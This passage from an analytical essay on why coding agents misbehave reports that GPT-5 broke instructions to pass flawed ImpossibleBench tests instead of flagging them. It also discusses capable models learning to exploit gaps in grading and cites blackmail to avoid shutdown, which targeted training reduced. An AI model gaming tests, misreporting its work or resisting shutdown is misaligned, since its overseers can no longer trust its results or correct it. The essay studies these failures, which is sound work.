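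The clearest evidence of misdirected aims is when an agent has the instructions it needs but breaks them to pass the tests. GPT-5 often did this on the SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, even under the strictest prompt, although it could have stopped and reported the flawed tests.

Sometimes the explanations overlap. An agent that writes tidy code only on request has the skill, and it may have lacked the information that tidiness mattered. But training on tests may also have taught it that tidiness doesn't usually count. An easy experiment would be to show a model its own patch in a new session, without saying who wrote it, and ask for a review. If the review flagged the pasted rule, the model could evidently recognise the problem.

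Leike describes a related measure that compares how well a model can detect flaws with how well it points them out when asked. The gap was surprisingly small in OpenAI's tests, but it didn't shrink in larger models.

The differences between these explanations matter for alignment because greater capability affects each kind of failure differently. More capable models should fail less often from lack of skill, and they may get better at working out what a project needs or asking when they can't. But if training has taught a model to pursue high grades, greater capability could make it better at finding gaps in the grading. This risk remains even if, as Millidge argues, AI systems will understand what people want, because a model can understand an instruction and still break it.

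Developers can train against misbehaviour they can see. Leike reports that targeted training data almost eliminated one kind, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Wentworth objects that the same process also rewards misbehaviour the judges overlook. The discount rule pasted into twenty places could be a small example, but none of the coding studies shows an agent foreseeing that kind of trouble and choosing the shortcut anyway.
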